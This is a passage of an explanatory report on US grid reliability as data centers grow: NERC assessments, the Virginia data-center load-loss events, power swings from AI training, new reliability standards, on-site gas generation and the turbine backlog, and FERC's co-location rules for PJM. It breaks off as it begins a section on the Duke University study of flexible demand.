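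PJM wasn't on NERC's summer list either, even though it had to use emergency measures in July. NERC put PJM's margin at 26% under expected conditions and 3.8% in an extreme case with higher demand and more plant failures. July 2 was close to the extreme case, with demand within 1 GW of the level that PJM expects in only one summer in ten.

Location partly explains the contrast with PJM's auctions. North America added 15 GW of batteries in a year, but the 2028/29 auction and the utilities that supply themselves secured only 478 MW of accredited battery and hybrid capacity in PJM. Solar supplies 1% of PJM's accredited capacity. A new battery in Texas can't help meet demand on a hot evening in Virginia because the two states are on separate grids.

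NERC also judged in November that the grid was better prepared for the winter of 2026–27 than for the previous one, according to *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* (Walton, 2026). Its main worry is fuel. In very cold weather, bottlenecks in pipelines and transmission lines could cause shortages in parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England, even where there are enough power plants.

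John Moura of NERC warned in a webinar that better summer conditions don't mean "overall reliability risk is declining", according to NRECA, the association of electric cooperatives (*NERC*, 2026).

NERC's longer-range ratings are much worse. Its January 2026 assessment rated 13 of 23 areas at elevated or high risk within five years. According to POWER Magazine, supply in a high-risk area would either miss an official reserve target or fail to keep outages to roughly one day in ten years. An elevated rating usually means a shortage only in extreme weather. The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, lists five areas that NERC expects to reach high risk by 2030: PJM, MISO, ERCOT, and the Northwest and Basin areas of the West. New York's projected shortfall starts in 2033.

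MISO and ERCOT can look safe in 2026 and risky by 2030 because the summer assessment compares existing plants with demand a few months away, while the long-term assessment compares plants likely to be built with forecast demand. The uneven counting that Brooks and colleagues criticized also makes future shortages look larger in the long-term assessment. Utilities in PJM have already lowered the forecasts behind its latest shortfall, so NERC may have to soften its rating there. Even then, the equipment delays would remain, and they also affect the other four areas.

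Winter demand may become harder to meet than summer demand. In its 2026 forecast, PJM projected that its peak demand would grow by 2.7% a year in winter and 2.4% a year in summer over 20 years, and new solar farms do little to meet winter peaks before dawn.

### Orders to keep old plants open

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order power plants to run in an emergency. PJM asked for such orders during the July heat waves and again on September 1, when the Department of Energy told it to dispatch specified units (*Federal Power Act Section 202(c)*, 2026). The Trump administration has also used emergency orders to stop owners from closing old plants.

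NERC's good summer outlook didn't count the plants whose retirements were delayed, as Canary Media (2026) pointed out. Tyson Slocum of the watchdog group Public Citizen said this confirmed that the delays were unnecessary and kept more reliable sources off the grid. His claim that they weren't needed holds for normal summer weather. It is weaker for a day like July 2, when PJM needed every generator it had, though an old plant helps only if it starts.

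In the Northwest, NERC's assessment for the winter of 2025–26 found enough capacity for expected peaks. It warned, however, that utilities would probably need outside help in extreme cold, and that the help might not be available if the cold covered the whole region. An emergency order for the region relies on this assessment, and Washington State has asked the Department of Energy to reconsider and suspend the order.

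Someone also has to pay for a plant that would otherwise have closed. A federal order requires TransAlta to keep one unit of its Centralia power plant in Washington State available. On October 19, FERC rejected the company's plan to recover the cost. It was the second rejection, but TransAlta can try again.

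## Can data centers destabilize a grid that has enough power?

On the morning of July 22, 2026, PJM had generating capacity to spare. Demand was about 100 GW, compared with nearly 163 GW on the evening of July 2. Just before 8 a.m. a transmission line failed in northern Virginia, and within two minutes data centers drawing about 3.8 GW had switched to their own backup power. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, describes it as the largest transfer of this kind PJM has experienced. For several minutes the grid had too much power, so more power plants wouldn't have helped.

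AI training can also disturb the grid while a data center stays connected. Thousands of chips raise and lower their power use together, and these repeated swings can set off oscillations in the grid or wear out equipment. There is much stronger evidence for sudden losses of demand, which grid operators have recorded repeatedly.

### From a voltage dip to a loss of demand

A short circuit on a transmission line lowers the voltage across the surrounding area until circuit breakers isolate the line, usually in less than a tenth of a second. House lights may flicker, but a server's power supply can typically run for only about 20 milliseconds without adequate voltage, so data centers put an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) between the grid and the servers.

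How long a data center stays off the grid depends on its uninterruptible power supply (UPS) and control settings. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, a battery UPS takes over instantly and returns the load to the grid once the voltage recovers. A rotary UPS uses a spinning flywheel to supply power while a diesel engine starts, and staff typically have to switch the load back by hand. Some data centers also count voltage dips, a scheme that *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (Bauer, 2025) calls "3 strikes you're out". After a set number of dips, typically three in one minute, the site moves to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it.

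The switch helps the data center's owner by keeping the servers running, but it suddenly leaves the grid with more supply than demand, so the grid's frequency rises. Voltage rises too, because less of it is lost in lines and transformers when they carry less current. Utilities also install capacitor banks to hold up the voltage in areas of heavy demand, and these keep raising it until someone disconnects them.

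### Virginia, July 2024

The best-documented case began at about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, when a lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line. The line's breakers opened and closed again automatically, as they often do on overhead lines in case a fault is temporary. This fault was permanent, so each reclosing caused another short circuit. The line had six faults in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but each reduced the local voltage to 25–40% of normal.

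The first three voltage dips came within 16 seconds. At the third, about 1,260 MW of data-center demand left the grid. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all from data centers, and utility equipment did not disconnect any of them. NERC attributes most of the loss to repeated reclosing combined with controls that count voltage dips, both of which operated as their owners had set them.

Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and settled after about four minutes. Voltage reached 7% above normal, and operators disconnected capacitor banks to lower it. The 1,260 MW of load stayed off the grid for hours because people at the data centers had to reconnect it manually.

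NERC judged that neither the frequency nor the voltage had reached a dangerous level, so the headline of Data Center Dynamics' article about the 60 data centers involved, *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*, is more alarming than the findings support. But NERC was concerned that operators hadn't expected the loss of demand. They plan for the sudden failure of a large power plant, but had not seen this much demand disappear at once.

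If the 1,500 MW of demand had returned all at once, operators would have faced a sudden shortage of supply instead of a surplus. NERC therefore recommends that operating agreements with large customers limit how fast those customers reconnect.

### Virginia, July 2026

Another 1,500 MW or so of data center load in Dominion's territory transferred to backup power on February 17, 2025, according to PJM. The 2026 event was more than twice as large.

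It started when one of two wires in a bundle pulled out of its metal sleeve, apparently after badly tightened bolts caused overheating. The table follows the preliminary timeline that Dominion presented alongside Wharton.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:56:09 | The line fails. Breakers open, close at once and open again |
| 7:56:25 | One end of the line closes onto the fault and reopens |
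| 7:56:30 | The other end does the same |
| 7:56:33 | 2,970 MW of demand leaves the grid |
| 7:57:25–7:57:30 | Both ends make a last attempt and stay open |
| 7:57:40 | Another 1,099 MW leaves |

Dominion's demand fell 22%, from 17,448 MW to 13,579 MW. The lost load equaled about 60% of the combined maximum demand of the two data-center clusters in northern Virginia. The protection equipment on the line worked correctly and cleared each fault in two or three cycles, or 33–50 milliseconds.

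Four voltage dips preceded the first loss, which suggests that dip-counting controls were involved again. PJM says only that the cause was probably the sites' ride-through, their ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance.

The second loss is more worrying. PJM says the first disconnections raised the voltage, which then caused more data centers to disconnect. If so, one loss of demand can cause another, and the size of the original fault no longer limits how much demand is lost. Voltage dips could also explain the second loss, because the breakers' last attempts to reclose came 10 to 15 seconds before it and would have caused more dips. A full analysis should be able to separate the two effects.

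To lower the voltage, automatic switches and operators disconnected capacitor banks, Dominion switched on reactors, and nearby generators adjusted automatically. PJM brought its imbalance back within limits in nine minutes (NERC's rules allow 30), and the customers returned to the grid within half an hour. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, still blamed the data centers' settings. PJM quoted him as saying, "We feel they are disconnecting too early."

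### How far a loss moves the frequency

A simple estimate divides the lost demand by the grid's response, the number of megawatts it takes to move the frequency by one hertz:

rise in frequency ≈ demand lost ÷ grid response

The Virginia events provide two estimates of that response for the eastern grid, assuming that the frequency was exactly 60 hertz before each fault:

- 2024: 1,500 MW ÷ 0.047 Hz ≈ 32,000 MW per Hz
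- 2026: 3,800 MW ÷ 0.092 Hz ≈ 41,000 MW per Hz

Each gigawatt lost therefore raised the peak frequency by about 0.02–0.03 hertz. The two estimates may be closer than they look, because frequency always drifts slightly and a starting point of 60.01 hertz in 2024 would raise the first estimate to 41,000 as well. The response also changes with the number and type of generators running.

PJM now serves about 10 GW of large computing sites (PJM, 2026). If they all disconnected at once, the grid's frequency would rise by 0.24–0.31 hertz, assuming the response stayed proportional for a loss that large. If they all reconnected at once, the frequency would dip to about 59.7 hertz, still above the roughly 59.5 hertz at which automatic power cuts typically begin. Voltage is therefore probably a more immediate danger than frequency on the eastern grid, because voltage depends on local conditions and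 the sites are close together. The frequency margin will also shrink as more sites connect, and PJM forecasts up to 30 GW of additional sites by 2030.

These ratios don't apply to Texas. Its grid is several times smaller than the eastern one, so the same loss would change its frequency much more.

### Repeated losses in Texas

The Texas losses have been smaller but more frequent, and the best-known ones involve cryptocurrency mines. Compute Law Blog, citing a NERC presentation, counts 25 losses of 100 to 400 MW each between November 2023 and January 2025. The blog is a weak source because it gives 1,800 MW for the Virginia event of February 2025, while PJM gives about 1,500 MW.

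There is better evidence for the underlying problem. NERC (2026) reviewed how cryptocurrency mines react to voltage dips during faults that the grid's protection clears normally, the same conditions as in Virginia. In an April presentation, NERC (2026) also cited disturbances involving Texas mines as one reason for extending its programs to large loads.

A mine and an AI data center leave the grid for different reasons, but the grid loses the demand either way. A mine can stop working, while a data center usually has to switch to backup power to keep its customers' services running.

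### The rhythm of AI training

Thousands of chips work in step to train a large AI model. Each chip processes its share of the data, then all of them exchange results before starting the next round. The chips draw much more power while calculating than while waiting for one another, so the whole site's demand rises and falls with each round. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported that such pauses can change a data center's demand by tens of megawatts almost instantly.

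If 100,000 chips each draw 1,000 watts for one second and 400 watts for the next, their total demand swings between 100 MW and 40 MW. By the estimate above, a single 60 MW change would move the eastern grid's frequency by about 0.002 hertz, far too little to matter.

Swings in demand are more dangerous when they repeat. Generators in distant parts of a grid can speed up and slow down against each other, like weights joined by springs, typically in cycles of one to ten seconds. If the demand swings match that rhythm, each one adds to the motion. A turbine's shaft twists at its own, faster rhythm, and repeated twisting can fatigue the metal.

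Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, studied these power swings in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), using data from working systems. They warn that the swings grow with the size of the training job, and that swings at certain frequencies could physically damage grid equipment. They tested remedies on real hardware and in a Microsoft simulator.

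One remedy is software that keeps power use steadier by giving the chips extra work during the pauses, although the results of that work may be useless. Newer Nvidia chips can do something similar in hardware, by limiting how fast their power rises and falls and keeping it above a set floor. Both methods waste electricity. In the example above, a floor of 800 watts would cut the swing from 60 MW to 20 MW but raise average demand from 70 MW to 90 MW, or 29%. If the pauses took up only a tenth of the time, the increase would be about 4%.

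Batteries and other storage can smooth the swings without the extra computing. They charge during the pauses and discharge during the calculations, so the grid sees something close to the average. The energy involved is surprisingly small:

30 MW × 1 second = 30 megajoules ≈ 8.3 kilowatt-hours

The storage needs to hold only a fraction of the energy an American home uses in a day. But it must deliver 30 MW on demand and repeat the cycle 43,200 times a day, which is hard on batteries. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining software, chip controls and storage, since each makes up for some of the others' weaknesses.

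Engineers are still looking for better hardware. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) proposes electronics that counteract power swings, and *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) combines hybrid energy storage with predictive control. *EasyRider* (2026) addresses sudden power changes during training.

There is little public evidence that AI training has already disturbed a large grid. NERC says it has observed significant oscillations involving computing sites, but its July summary, *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), doesn't link them to AI training. There are still good engineering reasons to act early, because swings in power demand grow with the size of the training job and the companies training the largest models have described the problem themselves.

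### NERC's alert of May 4

In September 2025, NERC first asked the industry how it was handling large computing sites, and the answers showed that utilities and grid operators generally lacked adequate procedures. On May 4, 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level, titled *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*. The alert lists seven "essential actions" and went to utilities, planners and grid operators, but not to data centers, which weren't yet subject to NERC's rules.

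| Action | What NERC wants |
|---|---|
| 1. Modeling | Planners specify the data they need about each site, including its size, backup-power settings, speed of power changes and intended use |
| 2. Studies | Planners work out how much computing load an area can take before it becomes unstable, and which faults could make many sites leave at once |
| 3. Changes | Planners treat growth, new electrical settings or a new use, such as AI training at a former cryptocurrency mine, as a reason to study a site again |
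| 4. Commissioning | Transmission owners test new sites, if possible at full load, at no load, and with voltage 10% above and below normal |
| 5. Protection | Planners and transmission owners fix weaknesses that could let a routine fault cut off a site, and work with customers on ride-through |
| 6. Recording | Transmission owners install devices that record how sites behave during disturbances |
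| 7. Communication | Grid operators set up direct contact with the sites and issue instructions to prevent emergencies |

The fifth action's target is that a routine fault shouldn't interrupt a site's supply, but this excludes cases in which the customer chooses to disconnect from the grid, as the data centers in Virginia did. For those cases, the alert only asks transmission owners to seek improvements from their customers "where possible".

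The recorders and models in the other actions may be more useful at first. A planner who knows that 3 GW of data centers will disconnect after the third dip can study that event in advance. The utility could also space out its reclosing attempts so that three dips don't occur within a minute, although a line with a temporary fault would then take longer to return to service.

### Were the seven actions mandatory?

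Many descriptions of the alert wrongly suggest that recipients had to carry out all seven actions. MRO's *NERC to Host FAQ Webinar on Level 3 Computational Load Alert Requirements*, a notice from a regional reliability organization, says the alert "requires applicable entities to implement specified actions". NERC probably contributed to the confusion by writing in its July update that registered entities "must implement" the actions.

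The alert "does not create a mandatory obligation" to take these actions, and no one faces a penalty for not taking them. NERC's rules required recipients only to acknowledge the alert by May 11 and report on their progress by August 3. A utility could therefore comply by reporting that it had done nothing, as long as it wasn't breaking any existing reliability standard.

NERC must give FERC an anonymized summary of the US responses. No summary appears to be public yet, so it isn't clear how many utilities have adopted the actions.

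### The first binding standards

NERC can enforce its standards only against companies that fall within its registration rules. In April 2026, it proposed extending those rules to sites with a load of at least 20 MW, including 1 MW or more of computing, that connect at 60 kilovolts or above. In August, it raised the load threshold to 50 MW and the voltage threshold to 100 kilovolts, but the April figures still appear in many reports.

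The narrower rule would still cover most of the load. Brinckman (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Standards*, puts active US data-center load at 41.8 GW and expects another 37.7 GW by the end of 2027. About 86% of the combined load would be at sites over the 50 MW threshold. Texas's 75 MW threshold for large loads would cover about 80%.

FERC then made NERC's schedule binding. Its July 16 order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), gave NERC until December 31 to file its first standards for computing sites and until March 1, 2027, to submit a plan for the next ones. The order came six days before the largest load loss in PJM's history.

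*NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) describes the three draft standards. The first covers grid studies and models, and requires owners to supply data on how their sites behave during faults and update it at least every 13 months. The second requires data centers to share operating data, stay in contact with grid operators and follow their instructions. The third covers disturbance recorders and the coordination of protection settings. Much of this repeats the May alert, but the standards would be enforceable and apply directly to data-center owners and operators.

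None of the three sets a minimum for ride-through, so a data center could comply with all of them and still leave the grid after three dips, as long as it accurately reported that it does so. NERC began with procedures it could adapt from existing standards and expects to add ride-through requirements in 2027. Those would specify which disturbances a site must tolerate and how quickly its demand must return afterward. A site could still use its batteries during a dip if it promptly returned to grid power.

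The first standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*), but they still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). By December, NERC and PJM had sent proposals to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Brinckman expected FERC to approve NERC's standards in the first quarter of 2027.

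Texas is ahead on ride-through. The first data centers built to its new standard are about to open, according to *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (Cooper, 2026). Cooper runs ON.energy, an equipment vendor that stands to gain from such rules, but a working group of NERC experts has also recommended nationwide voltage requirements based on the Texas approach, with some changes.

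PJM also acted without waiting for NERC. On November 16, it asked FERC to approve voltage and frequency ride-through requirements for computing sites of 50 MW or more, effective January 16, 2027. New sites would have to show that they comply before connecting. Existing sites would have until a year after that date or a year after they begin commercial operation, whichever is later. PJM says the July 2026 event would have had smaller effects if data centers had met these requirements. But even if FERC approves the proposal on schedule, the sites that left the grid that morning could keep their current settings until January 2028.

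## Can the companies supply their own power?

A company can run a data center without the grid if it builds enough generators, but most of the best-known deals for new power still rely on the grid. Meta's campus in Louisiana, for example, is to run on gas plants that belong to the local utility. Building generators is also slow, because a large gas turbine ordered today takes about three years to arrive, at least twice as long as the data center takes to build.

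### What each arrangement still needs from the grid

An off-grid site generates all its own power. It skips the connection queue, takes no capacity from the region and can't disturb the grid's voltage or frequency. But its owner has to pay for spare generators, and a gas-fired site depends on its pipeline.

A site with its own generators needs fewer spare generators if it also has a grid connection. But the utility has to keep lines and generating capacity ready for the hours when the site's generators fail, even if the site draws nothing for the rest of the year. A site that wants full backup from the grid needs as large a substation as one with no generators, so it still has to wait for the transformer.

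Some developers use on-site generators mainly to open sooner. Charley Daitch, chief executive of the data-center developer Rowan Digital Infrastructure, told S&P Global that this was true of all Rowan's projects so far. Once a site is connected to the grid, the gas generators run very little.

Co-locating a data center with an existing power plant avoids long new lines, because the data center takes the plant's power before it reaches the transmission network. In 2024, Amazon bought a data-center campus next to the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. When a co-located plant shuts down for repairs or refueling, its data center has to use grid power or stop operating. The grid also has to replace the power that the data center takes and the plant used to send to other customers.

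A contract for new power elsewhere leaves the data center fully dependent on the grid. If a company pays for a solar farm 200 miles away, the farm feeds its output into the grid and the data center takes power out like any other customer. The data center still needs a grid connection, and the region still needs enough capacity to supply it after dark.

### How the generators compare

Burning natural gas emits about 0.18 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of heat. Emissions per megawatt-hour of electricity therefore depend on how much of the heat a generator can use:

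emissions per MWh ≈ 0.18 tonnes ÷ efficiency

A combined-cycle plant uses the hot exhaust from its gas turbines to drive a steam turbine, and converts about 54% of the energy in its fuel into electricity. A small gas turbine alone converts about 36%, and a large gas engine about 41%. Fuel cells, which convert the gas chemically instead of burning it, reach about 52%.

In the table, the cost of a combined-cycle plant comes from Meta's project in Louisiana, and the cost of nuclear power comes from the two newest reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia. The times for small turbines, engines, fuel cells and solar are rough estimates that assume the manufacturer can deliver promptly.

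| Source | Time to first power | Cost | Reliability | CO₂ per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas plant | 3–4 years | About $2,500 per kW | High, but one failure can remove hundreds of MW | 0.33 tonnes |
| Small gas turbines | 1–3 years | High fuel use | High with a few spares | 0.50 tonnes |
| Gas engines | 1–2 years | More maintenance than turbines | High with a few spares | 0.44 tonnes |
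| Fuel cells | Under a year to 2 years | Usually more per kW than turbines | High, though the cells wear out | 0.35 tonnes |
| Solar with batteries | 1–2 years after permits | No fuel, but a very large site | Weak in long cloudy spells | None on site |
| Nuclear | A few years for a restart, about 10 for a new plant | More than $13,000 per kW | High between refuelings | None on site |

Solar needs a large site because even in sunny places a solar farm averages only about a quarter of its maximum output. Supplying a steady 1 GW would take at least 4 GW of panels, plus roughly 16 GWh of batteries to cover the 16 hours a day when the sun is low or down. A week of cloud would still empty the batteries. Most developers who need power within two years will therefore use some gas, even if they also build solar. Gas engines and turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which pollute the air nearby.

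### How many spare generators does an off-grid site need?

Suppose an off-grid site uses a constant 1 GW and must keep running when its largest generator fails. If all its generators are the same size, it needs

number of generators = (1,000 MW ÷ size of each, rounded up) + 1

| Size of each generator | Number needed | Total capacity | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MW | 3 | 1,500 MW | 50% |
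| 250 MW | 5 | 1,250 MW | 25% |
| 50 MW | 21 | 1,050 MW | 5% |
| 10 MW | 101 | 1,010 MW | 1% |

One spare isn't enough, because a second generator can fail while the first is under repair. If each machine is out of service 5% of the time and failures are independent, the site with five 250 MW turbines would be short of power for about 200 hours a year. A sixth turbine would cut that to about 20 hours and a seventh to under 2, but with seven, the site would have 1,750 MW of turbines to serve a 1,000 MW load. The site with 101 engines would have about five out of service at any time. With 115 engines, or 1,150 MW, it would also be short for less than 2 hours a year.

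Small machines therefore need far less spare capacity, though they burn more gas than a combined-cycle plant for the same output. PJM's target margin is only 20%, despite its many large plants, because the risk is spread across hundreds of them.

A turbine failure is also harder to handle off the grid. If one of five turbines producing 200 MW each fails, the other four must increase their output to 250 MW almost at once. Batteries can fill the gap while the turbines ramp up, and can also absorb the power swings of AI training. S&P Global lists major battery projects, operating or under construction, at xAI's Colossus data centers in Tennessee and Mississippi and at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas.

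### The turbine backlog

GE Vernova, one of the three big makers of gas turbines, had 122 GW of gas equipment under contract at the end of September 2026, according to *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026). GE Vernova reported 62 GW a year earlier. The company shipped 5 GW in the third quarter, and at that pace it would take about six years to deliver the equipment under contract.

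The other two have smaller backlogs. Jaffe (2026), in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*, put Siemens Energy's at 69 GW in August, more than four years of deliveries at the 15–16 GW it expected to ship in 2026. Customers' actual wait was shorter, about three years, probably because the company is adding production and some buyers don't want their turbines sooner. Jaffe gives two figures for Mitsubishi's backlog, 32 GW and 35 GW. The three backlogs total about 225 GW worldwide, well above PJM's peak demand in July.

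Data centers are only part of this demand. About 80% of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas customers are utilities and other traditional buyers, and 20% are buying for data centers. Those are shares of customers, so they don't show what share of the gigawatts will go to data centers.

All of them are paying more. GE Vernova expects its 2026 orders to cost about 50% more per kilowatt than its 2025 orders, although Ehsan notes that the figure covers one company and a year that hadn't ended. Costs have jumped similarly in Louisiana, where Entergy, the utility building the plants, expected the first three to cost $3.2 billion for 2.3 GW (about $1,400 per kilowatt). It expects the next seven to cost $12.9 billion for 5.2 GW (about $2,500 per kilowatt). The two budgets may not cover the same items, and one of the first plants is already over its original budget, according to Hawkins (2026), in *Entergy's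 Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval*.

The rush may be slowing. GE Vernova's total under contract rose by 21 GW in the last quarter of 2025, then by 17, 16 and 6 GW in the first three quarters of 2026. Martucci (2026) reports in *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer* that the company's chief executive, Scott Strazik, acknowledged the slowdown to investors. The total also includes slot reservations, where buyers have paid a deposit to hold a place on the production line but have not yet ordered, so some could drop out.

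But GE Vernova sold its first gas turbine slots for 2032 in the same quarter. Siemens Energy thinks high demand could last through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

More factories would shorten the wait. GE Vernova plans to raise its annual capacity from 20 GW to 30 GW by 2030, and Mitsubishi aims to double its 2024 capacity. The Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia is returning to the US market (Patel 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). But a factory takes years to pay for itself, so manufacturers don't want to expand for a boom that may end. An analyst quoted by Jaffe expects GE Vernova to complete its expansion only if future orders firm up.

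### What exists and what companies have only announced

In March 2026, Meta agreed with Entergy to pay for seven new gas plants for Hyperion, its Louisiana campus, in addition to the three that the state had approved in 2025. According to Fortune (2026), the ten plants would total 7.5 GW and increase Louisiana's generating capacity by more than 30%. Meta also agreed to help fund up to 2.5 GW of renewable energy and batteries.

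None of this was serving Meta at the start of December. Entergy was still building the approved plants, and the Louisiana Public Service Commission was due to vote on the other seven on December 16. Local groups had asked a judge to stop the vote, saying the commission adopted its fast-track procedure without telling the public (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

The planned 7.5 GW of gas plants makes sense for a campus that needs reliable power. A Meta spokesperson told EnergyNow (2026) that Hyperion will have about 5 GW of computing power and that the rest is for the broader campus. With the peak overhead Epoch AI assumes for hyperscalers, the site would need 6 GW, so the plants would leave a margin of 25%. Because the plants belong to Entergy and feed its network, other customers could use any surplus. Those customers could also end up paying for the plants,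 since Meta has agreed to cover the first three for only 15 years, according to The Lens.

Alphabet agreed in December 2025 to pay $4.75 billion, plus debt, for Intersect, a developer that builds power plants and data centers side by side. The deal included Intersect's team and several gigawatts of unfinished projects but excluded its operating plants in Texas and California, so it gave Alphabet almost no power it could use immediately.

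NextEra Energy, one of the largest US wind and solar developers, mostly sells power to data-center companies under contract. In October 2025, Google agreed to buy power from Duane Arnold, a 615 MW nuclear plant in Iowa that closed in 2020. NextEra aims to restart it in early 2029. Two months after the Google deal, Meta signed contracts with NextEra for about 2.5 GW of solar and batteries due to open between 2026 and 2028. Each of these projects will add to the power supply only once it is running.

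NextEra, one of the country's biggest power-plant builders, also has a deal to acquire Dominion Energy, northern Virginia's main utility. The acquisition might speed up construction there, but it adds no generating capacity by itself.

### FERC's rules for co-location in PJM

Until recently, PJM had no clear rules on what a data center beside a power plant should pay for the grid. Some sites could avoid most transmission charges while relying on the grid for backup, and transmission owners treated similar projects differently. On December 18, 2025, FERC unanimously found PJM's rules unjust and unreasonable and ordered PJM to offer four kinds of transmission service. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* describes them.

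| Service | What the customer gets |
|---|---|
| Full network service | PJM plans for the site's whole demand and bills for it, even if a plant next door supplies most of the power |
| Interim service | Power that PJM can interrupt until the upgrades for full network service are ready |
| Firm contract demand | A fixed amount of guaranteed grid use, reserved for at least a year |
| Non-firm contract demand | Grid use when there is room, with cuts before any firm customer |

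Suppose a 500 MW data center sits beside a 400 MW gas plant. It could reserve and pay for 100 MW of firm service through the supplier that buys its transmission, and PJM would plan and buy capacity only for that amount. If the gas plant failed, the data center would have to cut its use by 400 MW or face a penalty. To guarantee backup for its full load, it would need to reserve and pay for all 500 MW.

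This only works if a site can limit its use of grid power. In a second decision on June 18, 2026, FERC agreed with PJM that penalties should be strict (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026, *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part*). A customer that twice ignores an instruction to cut its use loses its transmission agreement. If the equipment that limits the site's use doesn't work properly, PJM suspends service for up to 120 days the first time and ends it the second time.

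The June decision also made the non-firm service more useful. PJM had wanted to offer it only when the neighboring power plant was out of service, but FERC required PJM to offer it every day that the lines have room.

A 2004 rule let utilities subtract a customer's on-site generation from its peak demand when calculating transmission charges. FERC accepted a 50 MW limit on this practice, but required PJM to apply it to the demand a utility can subtract at one location rather than to the size of the generator. Existing users can keep the old treatment for three years from the December order, and some contracts can keep it longer.

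FERC also dealt with existing plants that switch from serving the grid to serving a data center. Before the switch, the plant's owner must pay for any upgrades the grid needs to stay reliable. Those upgrades can prevent an overloaded line or a drop in voltage, but they don't replace the plant's output. Commissioner Chang warned in a separate statement that other customers could still bear some of the costs of co-location.

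FERC's chair, Laura Swett, predicted that clear rules would "release the bottleneck of large load investments", according to T&D World's *FERC Orders PJM to Clarify Rules for Data Centers* (2025). That may not happen soon, because PJM proposed to start the new services on June 1, 2029. FERC told PJM to justify that date and consider offering the interim and non-firm services sooner.

### Does private power relieve the grid?

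The answer depends mainly on whether the generators are new. The region in the earlier example has 115 GW of capacity and a peak demand of 100 GW, and there are four ways to add a 1 GW data center to it.

| How the data center gets its power | Grid capacity | Grid peak demand | Spare capacity | Reserve margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grid connection | 115 GW | 101 GW | 14 GW | 13.9% |
| All the output of an existing 1 GW plant | 114 GW | 100 GW | 14 GW | 14.0% |
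| New generators, off the grid | 115 GW | 100 GW | 15 GW | 15.0% |
| New 1.25 GW plant, connected to the grid | 116.25 GW | 101 GW | 15.25 GW | 15.1% |

A data center that takes over an existing plant uses as much of the region's spare capacity as one that connects to the grid. It may avoid the need for a new power line, but everyone else loses 1 GW of supply. If the plant fails and the data center has a right to grid backup, the spare capacity falls to 13 GW. The lost supply would be hard to replace in PJM. Wilson and colleagues cite an environmental group's estimates that the region adds 2–3 GW of supply and 5–7 GW of data-center demand each year.

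In the table, new generators relieve the grid only because the calculation leaves out where the turbines come from. If the off-grid site takes five 250 MW turbines that a local utility would otherwise have received, the region loses the chance to add 1.25 GW. There is some evidence that data centers are crowding out other buyers. Christian Bruch, chief executive of Siemens Energy, said in August that data centers and the United States had taken much of the company's capacity and that many other customers had put off their decisions.

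Companies that install fuel cells, solar panels or small engines compete less directly for large turbines, and they may add power that no utility was about to build. As the last row of the table shows, the grid can also gain more from a connected site than from an isolated one, because the connected site's spare generators can help supply other customers on a hot evening if the rules and air permits allow it.

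Off-grid sites still draw on the shared gas supply. A data center that uses a steady 1 GW from an efficient combined-cycle plant burns about 150 million cubic feet of gas a day. Ten such sites would use 1–2% of US production, which the country could probably supply. Pipeline capacity is a tighter limit, especially in the cold weather that worries NERC, when homes need gas for heating and power plants need it for electricity. S&P Global reports that a company is seeking federal approval for a 13-mile pipeline in Louisiana just to supply Entergy's new plants.

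### Gas and the climate targets

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all aim to use 100% renewable energy and reach net-zero carbon emissions, Daitch noted to S&P Global. Gas makes the net-zero goal much harder to reach. Data centers with 5 GW of computing power use about 35 TWh a year, according to Epoch AI's cost model. If Hyperion got all of that from combined-cycle gas plants, the plants would emit about 12 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, as much as 2.6 million typical American cars. Methane leaks from wells and pipelines would add to the warming.

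The 2.5 GW of renewable capacity that Meta has agreed to help fund would offset only a small part of this. Even if all of it were solar, it would produce about 5.5 TWh a year, or 15% of what the campus uses.

A company can still meet a renewable energy target while it runs on gas. If it buys gas power from a utility such as Entergy, the usual accounting rules let it also buy certificates for as much wind and solar power as it uses in a year, wherever and whenever that power was generated, and report low emissions from the electricity it buys. But the certificates can't cancel emissions from a gas turbine that the company owns, because those count as the company's direct emissions.

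## Can data centers use less power when the grid is short?

In field trials, AI computing clusters have cut their power use by a quarter for three hours while urgent work kept running. If data centers did this reliably on the days when the grid is most strained, existing power plants could serve many more of them. PJM wanted to require new data centers to accept such cuts, but FERC rejected most of its plan in October 2026.

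### The Duke study

Utilities build for the hottest and coldest hours of the year, which leaves much of their equipment idle the rest of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), found that average demand across 22 US grid areas was 53% of peak demand. The study also estimated how much new load those areas could serve if the new customers accepted brief cuts in power.

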